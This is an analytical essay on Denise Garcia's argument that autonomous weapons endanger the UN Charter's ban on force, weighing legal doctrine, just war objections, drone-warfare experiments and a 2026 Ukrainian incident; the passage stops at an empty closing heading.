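# Denise Garcia's argument that lethal AI threatens the UN Charter's ban on force

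## The Charter's rules on force and Garcia's argument

The United Nations Charter, the treaty that founded the UN in 1945, forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. Denise Garcia, a political scientist at Northeastern University, has argued since 2014 that weapons that can choose their own targets endanger this ban. In 2018 she published the article "Lethal Artificial Intelligence and Change: The Future of International Peace and Security" in *International Studies Review*.

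Most of the debate over such weapons is about how they would be used in war, including whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian and who is responsible when it can't. Garcia shares those worries, but she also makes a claim about a government's decision to go to war in the first place, which has had less attention. Law School Policy Review (2021) noted that the UN talks on autonomous weapons had dealt mainly with the law on conduct in war and had left the law on starting one under-investigated.

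### The ban and its exceptions

Article 2(4) of the Charter bans both the threat and the use of force between states, so a government that fights rebels on its own soil does not breach it. Most lawyers treat the core of the ban, the rule against aggression, as a peremptory norm, which states cannot opt out of by agreement. Garcia (2016) relies on that status in *Future arms, technologies, and international law*.

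The ban has two exceptions. The first is self-defence. Under Article 51, a state may use force, alone or with allies, if an armed attack occurs. It must report its actions to the Security Council, and the right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. Customary law also requires the force to be necessary and proportionate to the attack. The second exception is force authorised by the Council. Under Chapter VII, the Council can permit states to use force once it finds that a situation threatens or breaches the peace. At least nine of its fifteen members must agree, and none of the five permanent members may veto the decision. This system of responding jointly to threats is called "collective security".

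The scope of self-defence has long been disputed, and many states accept force against an imminent attack. Garcia's 2016 article holds that self-defence can only repel an actual attack, never punish one, and that "anticipatory" self-defence has no basis in international law. Her example of lawful force is Afghanistan after September 11, which she says the Security Council authorised. In fact, the Council's resolutions of September 2001 recognised the right of self-defence, the United States invoked Article 51, and the Council authorised an international force for Kabul only in December. The error is small, but the strict reading matters a good deal because the narrower the exceptions are, the more of today's cross-border strikes count as violations and the weaker the ban already looks.

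### One strike under two bodies of law

The Charter's rules on when a state may use force make up the law on resort to force, which lawyers call *jus ad bellum*. Humanitarian law, or *jus in bello*, governs how each side fights, regardless of which side was right to start. The same act can be lawful under one and unlawful under the other.

Suppose state A, at peace with its neighbour B, sends an armed robot across the border. The robot locates an army post, holds fire while a farmer drives past, and kills eleven soldiers with a munition that damages nothing else. The strike starts an armed conflict, so humanitarian law applies from the first shot. Under that law, the attack was conducted lawfully, because soldiers are lawful targets and no civilian was harmed. But A has still broken Article 2(4), because B had not attacked it and the Security Council had not authorised force. B may now fight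 back in self-defence, but if it shells A's towns at random, it commits a war crime.

Humanitarian law is designed to apply regardless of who started a war. If an aggressor's soldiers lost all protection because their government's cause was unlawful, they would have little reason to spare anyone else. As a result, even perfect compliance with humanitarian law does not show whether the war should be happening.

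The legal result would be the same if a pilot replaced the robot. The International Court of Justice held in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that the Charter's provisions apply to any use of force, whatever the weapon. The example shows that a robot strike can satisfy humanitarian law and still be illegal, but this is equally true of an artillery strike. To identify a danger specific to autonomous weapons, Garcia has to argue that owning them will lead governments to make the unlawful decision more often.

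### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry, uses nearly the same definition, as does the US Department of Defense, which includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and list the International Committee of the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and many states among those who hold it. The government experts who discuss these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) settled on a similar definition in 2026. Theirs is a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons, and it adds that the system can engage a target in a way that results in loss of life.

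The standard definition does not require artificial intelligence. Lundgren and Wood point out that it covers missile interceptors, missiles that home in on radar, and even landmines, and they think it is too broad to be very useful in debate. In 2017, Britain's defence ministry used a far narrower definition, reserving the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction". It declared that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any.

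In Graduate Institute's *Killer Robots* (2015), Garcia defines these weapons in the standard way, as systems that can choose targets without further human intervention once someone has programmed and activated them. Her next sentence says that such weapons do not yet exist, which is inconsistent with that definition. Her examples in Global Challenges' *Welcome to the World of Killer Robots* (2019), a short piece that draws on her first essay of 2014, make the inconsistency clearer. She describes the Israeli Harop as a drone that can loiter for hours and then select targets on its own, and says that South Korean guard robots on the border with the North have an automatic mode for detecting body heat and opening fire. She calls these "forerunners", but at least the Harop meets her own definition.

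The fairest reading seems to be that Garcia means a narrower class of weapons. The weapons that bear on the ban on force are mobile ones that a government can send abroad to do what it would otherwise need soldiers for. Minefields can't move, and a ship's missile interceptor doesn't give a government a direct means of raiding a neighbour. Garcia quotes at length a July 2015 open letter by AI and robotics researchers that makes a similar distinction. The letter counted armed quadcopters that search for people matching preset criteria as autonomous weapons, but not cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones, and it called for a ban on *offensive* autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

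### Garcia and the 2018 article

Garcia received her doctorate from the Graduate Institute in Geneva in 2006. Her Northeastern University staff page lists her as vice-chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which academics founded in 2009 to press for limits on robot weapons. From 2017 to 2022 she sat on the International Panel for the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, which had ties to Germany's foreign ministry, and she has since joined the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military. She therefore writes as a participant in the campaign for a treaty, and this shows in places. For example, she cites "scientists at the International Committee for Robot Arms Control", her own organisation, for the view that judging proportionality takes a kind of knowledge robots could lack.

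Garcia's 2018 article appeared in a special issue on "Understanding Change in World Politics", which followed from the International Studies Association's 2017 conference in Baltimore. T.V. Paul of McGill University edited the issue with J. Andrew Grant after Paul's term as president of the association, the field's main professional body. GRENPEC's *T.V. Paul* (2026), a biographical page from the research network Paul directs, dates the issue to June 2018. The abstract of the introduction, which GRENPEC also carries, covers changes ranging from epochal transformations to incremental shifts in how states promulgate treaties. Another article in the issue, *The problem of peaceful change revisited* (2018), is about how the status quo can change without war. In this context, a new class of weapon matters mainly for how it might change the rules between states.

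By then Garcia had been making her case for four years. "The Case Against Killer Robots" appeared in *Foreign Affairs* in May 2014. The 2019 version covers software faults, hacking, erratic interactions between rival states' programs, and the difficulty of judging a strike beside a school, with a few sentences in the middle on the claim about starting wars. "Killer Robots: Toward the Loss of Humanity", about the loss of effective human control over war, followed in *Ethics & International Affairs* in April 2015, as governments gathered in Geneva for talks. A month later, *Foreign Affairs* published "Battle Bots". In its opening lines, reproduced in Northeastern Global News' *Denise Garcia*, Garcia writes that people now live between two eras of weaponry, the nuclear and the autonomous. Her long legal treatment is the 2016 article, which covers drones, autonomous weapons and cyber attacks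 together.

No published critique appears to address Garcia's 2018 article by name. Global Policy's *Book Review* concerns her 2023 book, *The AI Military Race*, and calls it a valuable contribution. Some scholars dispute the general claim, made by many people besides Garcia, that autonomous weapons make war more likely. Their objections apply to her argument only to the extent that it relies on the same reasoning.

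### The argument in five premises

The steps of the argument come from the 2016 article and the 2019 version of the 2014 essay. They show Garcia's views before and after the 2018 article but do not summarize that article.

1. *International security depends on rules that states share.* In 2016 Garcia frames this as a point about arms: security rests partly on the international regulation of weapons, and every state gains from having them controlled or prohibited. The point about force is in the essay, where she writes that the UN carefully built up thresholds for resorting to force over decades and that these norms have been "paramount" for global security.
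2. *Autonomous weapons lower the threshold for force.* Both texts say so. The essay rests the claim on casualties, and the 2016 article adds the difficulty of telling who is behind an attack.
3. *Easier resort to force damages the rules.* The essay holds that the UN's norms would be easier to break. The 2016 article predicts retreat from agreed law, and more violations of the norm against force.
4. *Humanitarian law cannot prevent this damage.* The 2016 article maintains that even weapons which one day obeyed humanitarian law would "disrespect other rules of international law".
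5. *States should therefore agree on limits before the weapons spread.* Garcia calls this preventive security governance, and for autonomous weapons she wants a treaty that prohibits them in advance. This is the conclusion of the 2016 article, and the essay also ends with a call for a ban.

Garcia's argument depends mostly on the second premise, which she supports with more than one mechanism. In the essay, she argues that a government that sends machines need not fear losing its own people, so it faces less resistance at home to going to war. She acknowledges that militaries cite this lower risk to their own people as the great merit of these weapons. In the 2016 version, she argues that as machines take over targeting, it gets harder to establish who carried out an attack, and a state that expects to escape blame has less reason to hold back. She says drones, autonomous weapons and cyber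 attacks together allow "warlike actions to occur but without the traditional costs associated with them". Less fear of casualties would make it easier to start open wars that voters can see, while concealment would encourage raids that nobody admits to.

Garcia claims that scholars agree unanimously on the lowered threshold. Her footnote cites one article, "The Next Drone Wars" by Sarah Kreps and Micah Zenko, and one article about drones doesn't establish a consensus about autonomous weapons. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, whom she cites elsewhere in the piece, had already disputed the lowered threshold in 2013.

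The concealment mechanism also conflates two problems, identifying which state sent the weapon and finding a person to blame when, as Garcia puts it, no human took the final decision. The second is a real difficulty for criminal law, which needs a culpable individual, but much less of one for the Charter, because Article 2(4) binds states, and a state is responsible for what its armed forces do with their equipment. If everyone knows that A sent the robot, A has broken the ban, even if none of its officers chose the eleven soldiers. A could avoid blame only by staying anonymous, which depends more on things like markings, launch sites and intercepted signals than on whether software picked the target.

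The essay uses "threshold" to refer to norms that the UN built, so it means a legal bar. Autonomous weapons would lower a practical one, the loss of life and political trouble that a government must accept before it fights. The Charter sets no minimum for either. Lowering this practical bar would also make it easier to defend a state under attack, or to carry out a mission that the Security Council has authorised but nobody wants to send troops on. The third premise therefore follows from the second only if a good share of the additional force would be unlawful, which Garcia doesn't argue separately. Her evidence, so far as she offers any, is the American drone campaign, which she describes as resting on a claim of self-defence that has kept expanding since 2001.

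Even there, her position changes. In the 2019 version of the essay, she argues that drone strikes, as currently conducted, violate all four branches of law that restrain violence, including the law on the use of force. In 2016 she is more careful, writing that nothing about drones is inherently illegal and that a strike on another state's territory is lawful if it complies with the law on the use of force. The 2016 position is the better account of the law. It is also hard to reconcile with her unqualified prediction that autonomous weapons "will" disrespect other rules, since by the same reasoning that would depend on who used them and where.

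The premise about damage to the rules is also thin on collective security, which these texts barely discuss. The 2016 article mentions the Security Council as a source of authority to use force but doesn't trace how more frequent raids would weaken it. States that can easily act alone could have less need to ask the Council, but Garcia does not make that argument there. In her later writing, she is more pessimistic about the law and focuses less on one kind of weapon. Northeastern Global News' *Military AI* (2023) describes her book as set against a backdrop of deteriorating international law and norms, which suggests that the decline has other causes as well. In *AI in military decision-making*, Garcia (2025) identifies the use of AI in nuclear command systems as the gravest long-term risk, and a summary of the same piece describes the norms on the use of force as already "being ignored".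 Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, introduce a special issue on AI that helps leaders decide whether to fight, which is a separate subject from weapons that choose targets.

Garcia's argument about humanitarian law is stronger, though the gap she describes is mostly different from the one in the border example. Her main complaint in 2016 is that humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, while states and police forces may use these weapons outside it. Human rights law governs there, and it rarely permits killing. The border example shows that even within an armed conflict, humanitarian law has no bearing on whether starting the conflict was lawful. Both points are correct. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review the legality of new weapons, but these reviews would not close the gap either. Garcia objects that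 only a handful of states carry them out regularly. A more basic problem is that a reviewer can test a weapon's accuracy but can't tell from the weapon which war a future government will use it in.

This makes the argument about force less vulnerable to technical progress than some of Garcia's other objections. Garcia writes, for example, that vision systems cannot tell a combatant from a child, which is a claim about the machines of the time. The argument about force would still hold if machines stopped making such mistakes. It might even get stronger, because a weapon that never hit a school would provoke less outrage at home and abroad, making it easier for a government to use.

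The last step of Garcia's argument, a treaty that would prohibit handing the decision to kill to a machine, doesn't follow easily from the rest. Even if states obeyed the treaty and a human operator approved every target, that operator could sit a thousand miles from the fighting, as drone pilots already do, and the government would still have no casualties of its own to fear. This lack of casualties is the essay's main reason for expecting more wars, and it applies to every kind of remote warfare. To single out autonomy, Garcia would have to show that removing the operator makes war easier to start than it already is when soldiers are kept away from the fighting.

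## Whether autonomous weapons make it easier to go to war

Garcia's second premise is that governments will meet less opposition at home and fight more often when fewer of their own soldiers are at risk. They may also be able to act sooner, without first calling up troops or winning a long public argument.

Amoroso's *Jus in bello and jus ad bellum arguments against autonomy in weapons* (2017) links these steps to the Charter. He argues that popular and parliamentary control has sometimes stopped governments from using force unlawfully, and that weapons that spare soldiers would relax that control. His example is the American decision not to attack the Assad government in Syria. The example is awkward for his argument because the public objected even though the 2013 plan, for air and missile strikes with no ground troops, put few American lives at risk.

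To illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers, suppose a government values victory over its neighbour at 10 and defeat at 0. With a 0.6 chance of winning, it expects to gain 6 from war. It then subtracts 5 for its likely casualties and 2 for the money it would spend.

| Who has the machines | Chance of victory | Expected gain | Casualties and money | Net result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
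| Neither side | 0.6 | 6 | 5 + 2 = 7 | −1 | Refrains |
| The attacker only | 0.6 | 6 | 1 + 2 = 3 | +3 | Attacks |
| Both sides | 0.25 | 2.5 | 1 + 2 = 3 | −0.5 | Refrains |

So the effect depends on who has the weapons. A government that has them is tempted to attack a neighbour that doesn't, and the temptation can disappear once the neighbour catches up. But the defender's task gets harder. When war cost 7, the attacker would go to war only if its chance of winning was above 0.7. At a cost of 3, a chance above 0.3 is enough.

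The numbers also depend on the government minding the loss of soldiers. A government that had always counted its casualties as a cost of 1 would already have attacked with soldiers, so machines would not change its decision. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, which models a confrontation between major powers over a third country, found that robots had no significant effect on Russian public support for intervening. It still concludes that autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving the prospects of success, lowering the economic cost and raising the political benefits of fighting. None of these effects is guaranteed, and each would be marginal.

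### What autonomy adds to remote control

Any technology that protects soldiers makes it easier to go to war. Body armour, cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones all do this, and nobody proposes to ban body armour on those grounds. Garcia therefore still needs a reason to single out autonomous weapons.

Amoroso answers that autonomy removes the limits that have kept drones from large-scale use in aggressive war. A remotely piloted drone needs a lot of satellite bandwidth and a radio link, which an enemy can jam, and it has to wait for its operator. He is right that an enemy can't stop a weapon by jamming its radio link if it doesn't need one. But his claim that autonomous weapons "cannot be jammed" goes too far, since an enemy can still interfere with satellite navigation or blind a camera.

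This is the best reply to the drone objection, and it changes the argument. In the illustration, replacing drones with autonomous weapons would leave the casualty cost at 1 but change the chance of victory and perhaps the financial cost. The danger is then that these weapons work better in large numbers, which would presumably help defenders too.

Amoroso also concedes that the legality of an attack under the Charter doesn't depend on the weapon. At least one lawyer has concluded from this that the law on resort to force has no bearing on autonomous weapons. Amoroso replies that this law does more than separate lawful attacks from unlawful ones. He cites a 1984 UN declaration that calls for state policies "directed towards the elimination of the threat of war", and argues that a policy of allowing autonomous weapons should have to meet that standard. The declaration is a General Assembly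 resolution, which doesn't bind states, and cheap artillery might fail the same test. The argument is more persuasive as a reason for negotiating a treaty. Amoroso uses it mainly against people who say that a ban would lead to more civilian deaths because machines could aim better than soldiers. Even if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians in each battle, they could kill more overall by leading to more battles.

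Walsh and Schulzke (2015), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, describe an argument by Zach Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu that states with no troops at risk would be more willing to stop atrocities abroad and could use more restraint in doing so. But on the usual reading of the Charter, a state that intervenes to stop mass killing without the Security Council's authorisation breaks Article 2(4), so some of the wars that Beauchamp and Savulescu welcome would be further breaches of the ban.

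Self-defence is a simpler case, because a state that expects to meet machines may decide not to invade, as in the last row of the table. If autonomous weapons helped defenders more than attackers, they could therefore lower the threshold for using force and still reduce the number of unlawful wars. Garcia's argument depends on these weapons helping attackers more, at least for some years and some pairs of states.

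### Objections from just war theory

Other critics of autonomous weapons make a moral argument. Just war theory, the philosophical tradition behind much of the law of war, holds that a war is justified only if it meets several conditions, including proportionality (the harm must not outweigh the good) and last resort. Philosophers call these conditions *jus ad bellum*, a term also used for the Charter's rules on force, but the two are separate.

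In *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*, Blanchard and Taddeo (2022) reject the objections that rest on these two principles. According to the proportionality objection, wars with fewer casualties look more acceptable, so there will be more of them and more total harm. They answer that nobody can add up the harm from a series of wars that haven't happened. They also think people in this debate confuse proportionality, a judgement about a whole war, with precision, a property of a weapon. Finally, they argue that new weapons change what war is, so counts of wars before and after their introduction are not comparable.

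Noel Sharkey and Peter Asaro object that autonomous weapons could undermine the principle that war must be a last resort. Sharkey argues that fewer military deaths would mean fewer disincentives to start wars, and Asaro fears that robots will help leaders take an unwilling nation to war. Blanchard and Taddeo respond that a leader who skips diplomacy violates the principle regardless of the weapon. They say it is an empirical question whether autonomous weapons would lead leaders to skip diplomacy more often.

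That is a fair criticism of the philosophy, but it barely affects Garcia's premise. Her argument requires only that leaders will break the rules more often, and Blanchard and Taddeo expressly allow that this may happen. Britain's defence ministry sponsored their research, which readers may want to take into account, as they would Garcia's campaign posts. The reply about the changing nature of war is the weakest one against her, because the Charter's categories don't change with each invention. An unprovoked strike across a border was a use of force in 1945 and still is, so researchers could in principle count such strikes and see whether the number goes up.

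Their own example of Kosovo gives Garcia's argument a little support. NATO bombed from high altitude in 1999 to keep its losses down, without authorisation from the Security Council, and critics said it had not exhausted the alternatives. But this is one case, involving piloted aircraft, and it can't show that NATO would have stayed out if the risk had been greater.

Heather Roff made a bolder argument in 2015, which Phillips (2021) sets out and then attacks in *The Automation of Authority*. Roff holds that even a state resisting plain aggression cannot satisfy proportionality if it plans to fight with autonomous weapons. She starts from the philosopher Thomas Hurka's rule that only benefits connected to the just cause count in a war's favour, while every foreseeable harm counts against it.

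Suppose state D meets an invasion by state A with a front line of machines. Roff first argues that A's attack then destroys only property, which can't justify killing anyone. Phillips answers that A is still threatening D's territory, which D may defend. Roff expects this reply, and says that D's calculation is correct only if the war has a single round, because over later rounds A's resentment makes a settlement harder to reach. She says American drone strikes in Iraq, Pakistan and Yemen helped terrorist groups recruit. She also says that other states will arm themselves in the same way, and that autonomous war will become more likely.

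Phillips is convincing about resentment, since any lopsided fight produces it and a state with a just cause doesn't have to please its attacker. He is less convincing about the spread of the weapons. He blames rash wars on bad policy and notes that the last-resort principle already forbids them, but this assumes that governments will follow the principle, which is the point in dispute. He also expects heavy oversight because the states able to build such weapons are mostly stable democracies, but Russia now seems to have built such a weapon.

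Even if Roff were right, her argument would give Garcia only limited support. Her argument is against the defender, whom Article 51 protects. Under the legal test of proportionality, a country under invasion doesn't have to weigh the arms race that might follow.

### Experiments with drones

Most of the evidence on whether safer weapons encourage war concerns remotely piloted drones. In early 2015, Walsh and Schulzke recruited more than 3,000 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, and gave each a mock news story about a planned American attack in Yemen. The story had twelve versions, each read by roughly 300 people. They varied whether the attack used drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops, and whether its purpose was to fight terrorists, restrain a hostile state, stop mass killings or prop up a government.

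Readers expected the fewest American casualties from drones and the most from ground troops. They were more willing to support a drone attack than a ground attack, whatever the goal, and they also preferred drones to piloted aircraft except when the goal was to stop mass killings. But the differences were small, about the size of the usual gap between men and women in support for force. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones could tip a closely divided public toward war but probably would not make an unpopular war popular.

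Even this small effect may not come from the soldiers' safety. People who read that the military has chosen drones may imagine a different conflict than those who read that it has chosen ground troops, perhaps one where troops would be in unusual danger. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, removed this clue by telling readers that the weather had decided the choice. Across three new experiments, support for drone strikes and for ground troops no longer differed. Walsh had also worked on the earlier study that found the effect.

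These findings weaken the claim that reducing the risk to soldiers makes the public more willing to go to war. They don't refute it, because the surveys measured opinion before any fighting began. A government may worry more about losing support in the second year of a war, as deaths mount, and a one-off survey can't measure that. Leaders may also act on a false belief about public opinion.

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) studied what happens after an incident. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team thirty minutes to plan a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft flying over an ally. The aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone for four teams and a crewed plane for the other three, with all four crew members killed.

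All three teams that lost a crew proposed military strikes, while none of the four that lost a drone did. Seven games is a small number, but the split is hard to attribute to luck. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three teams were going to propose strikes anyway, the chance that they would be exactly the three that lost a crew is 1 in 35. The players' remarks fit the result. One drone team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator", while a colonel whose team had lost a crew said "The gloves are off." Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers, who also chose milder retaliation for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

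All of the players were responding for the United States against a hypothetical opponent, but real events have sometimes gone the same way. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria.

Lin-Greenberg's *The Remote Revolution* (2025) only partly rebuts the fear that drones cause wars, though people sometimes read his work as a full rebuttal. He argues that drone operations are less likely to grow into wider wars, but he accepts that drones encourage leaders to use force. In MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he says that countries are "increasing the range of situations in which leaders are willing to deploy military force". He has also found that drones are more likely to be shot at. Alnajar, who reviewed the book, reports that officers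 were five times more likely to shoot down an Iranian drone than an equally threatening crewed jet.

Alnajar summarizes Lin-Greenberg's thesis as "more but milder conflicts" and complains that Lin-Greenberg never works out whether this means more or less violence overall. Total violence is what matters for human life, but an increase in the number of conflicts matters for the ban on force regardless of the total, because Article 2(4) has no exception for limited strikes that draw no military response.

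### How far the drone findings carry over

The casualty findings apply readily to autonomous weapons, which keep the attacker's soldiers at home just as drones do. For the same reason, the findings can't show that autonomous weapons make it easier to go to war than drones do.

The finding about restraint applies only in part. Lin-Greenberg's teams had to decide what to do after losing a machine. If state A loses a robot in a cross-border attack that kills soldiers from state B, A may well show restraint, but B is in much the same position as the teams that lost a crew. The wargames therefore give no reason to expect restraint from B.

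Public opinion might even make it harder to go to war with autonomous weapons than with drones. Many people who accept drones dislike the idea of a machine deciding to kill, and Amoroso cites a 2017 poll in which only about three in ten Americans supported using autonomous weapons. A government that moved from drones to autonomous weapons would save no more of its soldiers and could face more opposition at home. It is unclear how firm this dislike is. According to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a cross-national experiment from 2026, American experiments suggest support depends on context, and their frequent use of "terrorist" targets may have inflated approval.

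Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, come closer to testing Garcia's premise. In three experiments on a representative sample of Americans, they vary how much the machine does by itself and measure support for using military force, trust in the system, and blame for operators when a mistake kills civilians. This isolates the effect of autonomy, which comparing drones with ground troops cannot do. However, the experiments measure public opinion, and Garcia's premise is about governments.

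### Autonomous weapons in current wars

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises an investigation by *The New York Times*, explains why Ukrainian experts believe the drone responsible was fully autonomous. It had no antenna for contact with an operator, and none of the half-dozen drones in its group was transmitting. It carried a small Nvidia computer loaded with images of the terrain and code that showed which kinds of target it had learned to recognise. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, adds that the computer is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets.

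The experts think that a person programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and that it picked its own final target there, such as a propane tank. That meets the standard definition of an autonomous weapon, though a human had chosen the place. The evidence comes from one side in the war. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, and the published article doesn't show the one that killed the three people.

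If the account is right, it supports Amoroso on the technology. The drone had no radio link to jam, and its computer cost a few hundred dollars. But the account is very little evidence about the decision to go to war. Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022 with a large army and has accepted enormous losses since, so its government was evidently not waiting for a weapon that would spare its troops.

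Ukraine, too, is testing drones that select their own targets, in Russian-occupied Crimea, and Meduza mentions no reported deaths from those attacks. So Russia, as the aggressor, and Ukraine, in self-defence, are trying out much the same technology.

Carrer, Del Monte and Signorelli (2026), in *AI*, also name Gaza, Iran and Lebanon as testing grounds for military AI, but much of the AI they describe there is software that proposes targets for people to approve. None of these examples shows a government starting a war because it had autonomous weapons. That isn't strong evidence against Garcia, because armies try out new weapons where they are already fighting, so the first recorded uses would probably look like this whether or not she is right. A better test would be the behaviour of a state that had avoided attacking a neighbour for fear of casualties, then acquired these weapons before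 the neighbour did.

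## Whether the ban on force itself is weakened

More wars would not by themselves weaken the ban on force, since breaking a law does not repeal it. Garcia's 2016 article contains three versions of the claim that autonomous weapons threaten Article 2(4). The first is that any use of these weapons might violate the ban because of their nature. The second is that governments might use them to evade the ban, through attacks that the law doesn't cover or that nobody can prove. The third is that their use might erode the ban over the years, as governments get used to strikes they once condemned.

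### The Nuclear Weapons opinion

In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In its advisory opinion of July 1996, the Court found that the Charter's rules on force apply to every weapon and neither prohibit nor permit any particular one. It also declined to treat mere possession of nuclear weapons as an illegal threat, because that depends on whether the force a state is preparing to use would be illegal.

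The Court went further on self-defence. It held that the requirement of proportionality does not in itself rule out even nuclear weapons, although any force must also comply with humanitarian law (Kleczkowska 2023, *Autonomous Weapons and the Right to Self-Defence*). If using a bomb that can destroy a city doesn't automatically break the Charter's rules, neither does using a small drone whose software picks its target. So autonomous weapons do not violate Article 2(4) by their nature, and an unprovoked attack by a robot is already illegal.

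The opinion settles less about when a state may strike first. The Court said only that it could not decide whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival is at stake, and its conclusion doesn't mention striking first. Nathan Leys's 2020 article, *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, nevertheless reads the opinion as suggesting that such a state might use them before an attack arrives. Leys extends this logic to autonomous weapons because both kinds of weapon speed up war.

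### A border gun that fires by mistake

Suppose state B, after the robot raid by its neighbour A, lines its border with autonomous guns. One gun misidentifies a rescue helicopter on A's side as an attacker and shoots it down, killing four people. Nobody in B intended this. If Article 2(4) covers only deliberate force, B has not broken it, and a government could escape the ban by leaving decisions to machines.

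Lawyers disagree about how much intent matters. *AI and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* argues that responsibility is objective, so it depends on whether a state's operation caused the damage, regardless of whether the state meant to cause it or was careless. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) also favours looking at effects, and adds that opaque software makes anyone's state of mind harder to establish. Pobjie (2024), in *Elements of Prohibited Force*, gives intent a larger role. She thinks the Charter's protection of sovereignty supports requiring an intent to coerce, but also considers how serious the effects are and whether the two states already have a dispute. In March 2007, 170 Swiss infantrymen with rifles got lost and crossed into Liechtenstein, which made no official protest. Pobjie notes that hostile neighbours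 would probably have seen such an incursion differently.

Article 2(4) doesn't state a minimum level of force, but some incidents are probably too small to count. Mary Ellen O'Connell concludes from the Charter's drafting records that states wanted to ban military force above a trivial level (*Self-Defence, Pernicious Doctrines, Peremptory Norms*, 2019, her chapter in a book with Christian Tams and Dire Tladi). Four deaths and a destroyed helicopter are surely above that level.

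B might argue that it believed it was defending itself. Leys replies that mistaken self-defence is normally not self-defence, however reasonable the mistake. He cites the 2003 *Oil Platforms* case between Iran and the United States, in which the International Court of Justice held that the test of necessity is "strict and objective". Kleczkowska is more lenient and would excuse a state for a "fatal mistake" or an unforeseen collapse of the system feeding data to the weapon. The stricter view seems better for autonomous weapons. If honest error were an excuse, a government would have less reason to test its guns, and an aggressor could describe a deliberate attack as a malfunction.

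Even if B has broken the ban, A may not be entitled to shoot back. Article 51 requires an "armed attack", and the Court held in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) that only the gravest uses of force qualify. Leys suggests that an autonomous weapon's attack might not qualify at all if no commander directly ordered it, because the same judgment distinguished sending fighters across a border from supplying weapons. This argument is weak because the Court was discussing weapons that one state gives to rebels, who then decide how to use them, whereas B installed and switched on its own gun. The General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression also includes a state's use of "any weapons" against another state's territory.

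Leys's more modest alternative is to treat minor attacks by machines like small border clashes. In 2005 a claims commission for Eritrea and Ethiopia held that local border clashes between small infantry units are not armed attacks, even when people die. Under the same rule, B would still be responsible for the helicopter, but A could not go to war over it. This would help calm a crisis after a real accident, but it would also let a hostile government estimate how much damage its machines could do before the victim gained a right to fight back.

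### A weapon programmed to answer an attack

Kleczkowska concludes that there is no legal ground for ruling out autonomous weapons in self-defence in advance. In her view, a machine only carries out decisions that people made when they programmed it and switched it on, so legality depends mostly on those decisions. A missile interceptor such as Israel's Iron Dome is the easy case. Once an enemy has launched a missile, the attack has begun, even though nothing has been hit. Diplomacy could not work in the seconds that remain, and destroying the missile is hardly excessive.

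A system that automatically strikes back at enemy territory is much harder to justify. Under the test of necessity, the state must have no peaceful way to stop the attack, must respond fairly promptly, and must be trying to end the attack, not to punish it. Proportionality limits the scale of the response. In *Oil Platforms*, the United States had responded to the mining of one warship, which was badly damaged but not sunk, by destroying two Iranian frigates and several other vessels and aircraft. The Court found this disproportionate. A programmer would have to anticipate that kind of judgement for every possible attack, although human officers also misjudged proportionality when they planned the American operation.

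Kleczkowska opposes letting autonomous weapons strike before an attack. A state would first have to decide what counts as a threat, which data the machine should analyse, and how to tell that force was the last resort. Lawyers themselves disagree on these points. She thinks a state is more likely to let software assess the threat and have a person authorise the strike.

Leys assumes that a state may strike first when the need is "instant, overwhelming", a standard from a nineteenth-century dispute over the steamer *Caroline*. He worries mainly that two countries' weapons could react to each other so quickly that they start a war before anyone could intervene, much as competing trading programs helped to wipe about 10 percent off the Dow Jones index within minutes in 2010. During the Cuban missile crisis, by contrast, officers on the Soviet submarine B-59 had time to argue. They thought American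 ships were attacking them and considered firing a nuclear torpedo, but Vasili Arkhipov, the second-in-command, refused to consent.

The risk of error could also grow because states would have less evidence for judging whether an attack is coming. McFarland, in *Autonomous Weapons and The Jus Ad Bellum*, notes that armies have learned to recognise a coming attack from signs such as troop movements. An enemy that relies on autonomous weapons may not show those signs, and its machines may behave in ways the other side doesn't know how to interpret, so even a purely defensive deployment could look like a threat.

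But Leys also thinks that autonomous weapons could make states follow the law more closely. He proposes requiring a swarm of drones to take the first hit before firing back, unless human lives are in danger. If the swarm detects a missile that will destroy 5 to 10 percent of its drones, it can dodge but must wait for the explosion before firing. Few commanders would ask this of a pilot. The rule would prevent many mistaken first strikes and leave better evidence that an attack had happened. However, it depends on governments accepting a small military disadvantage in the middle of a crisis, when they are least likely to want one.

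### An attack that nobody can trace

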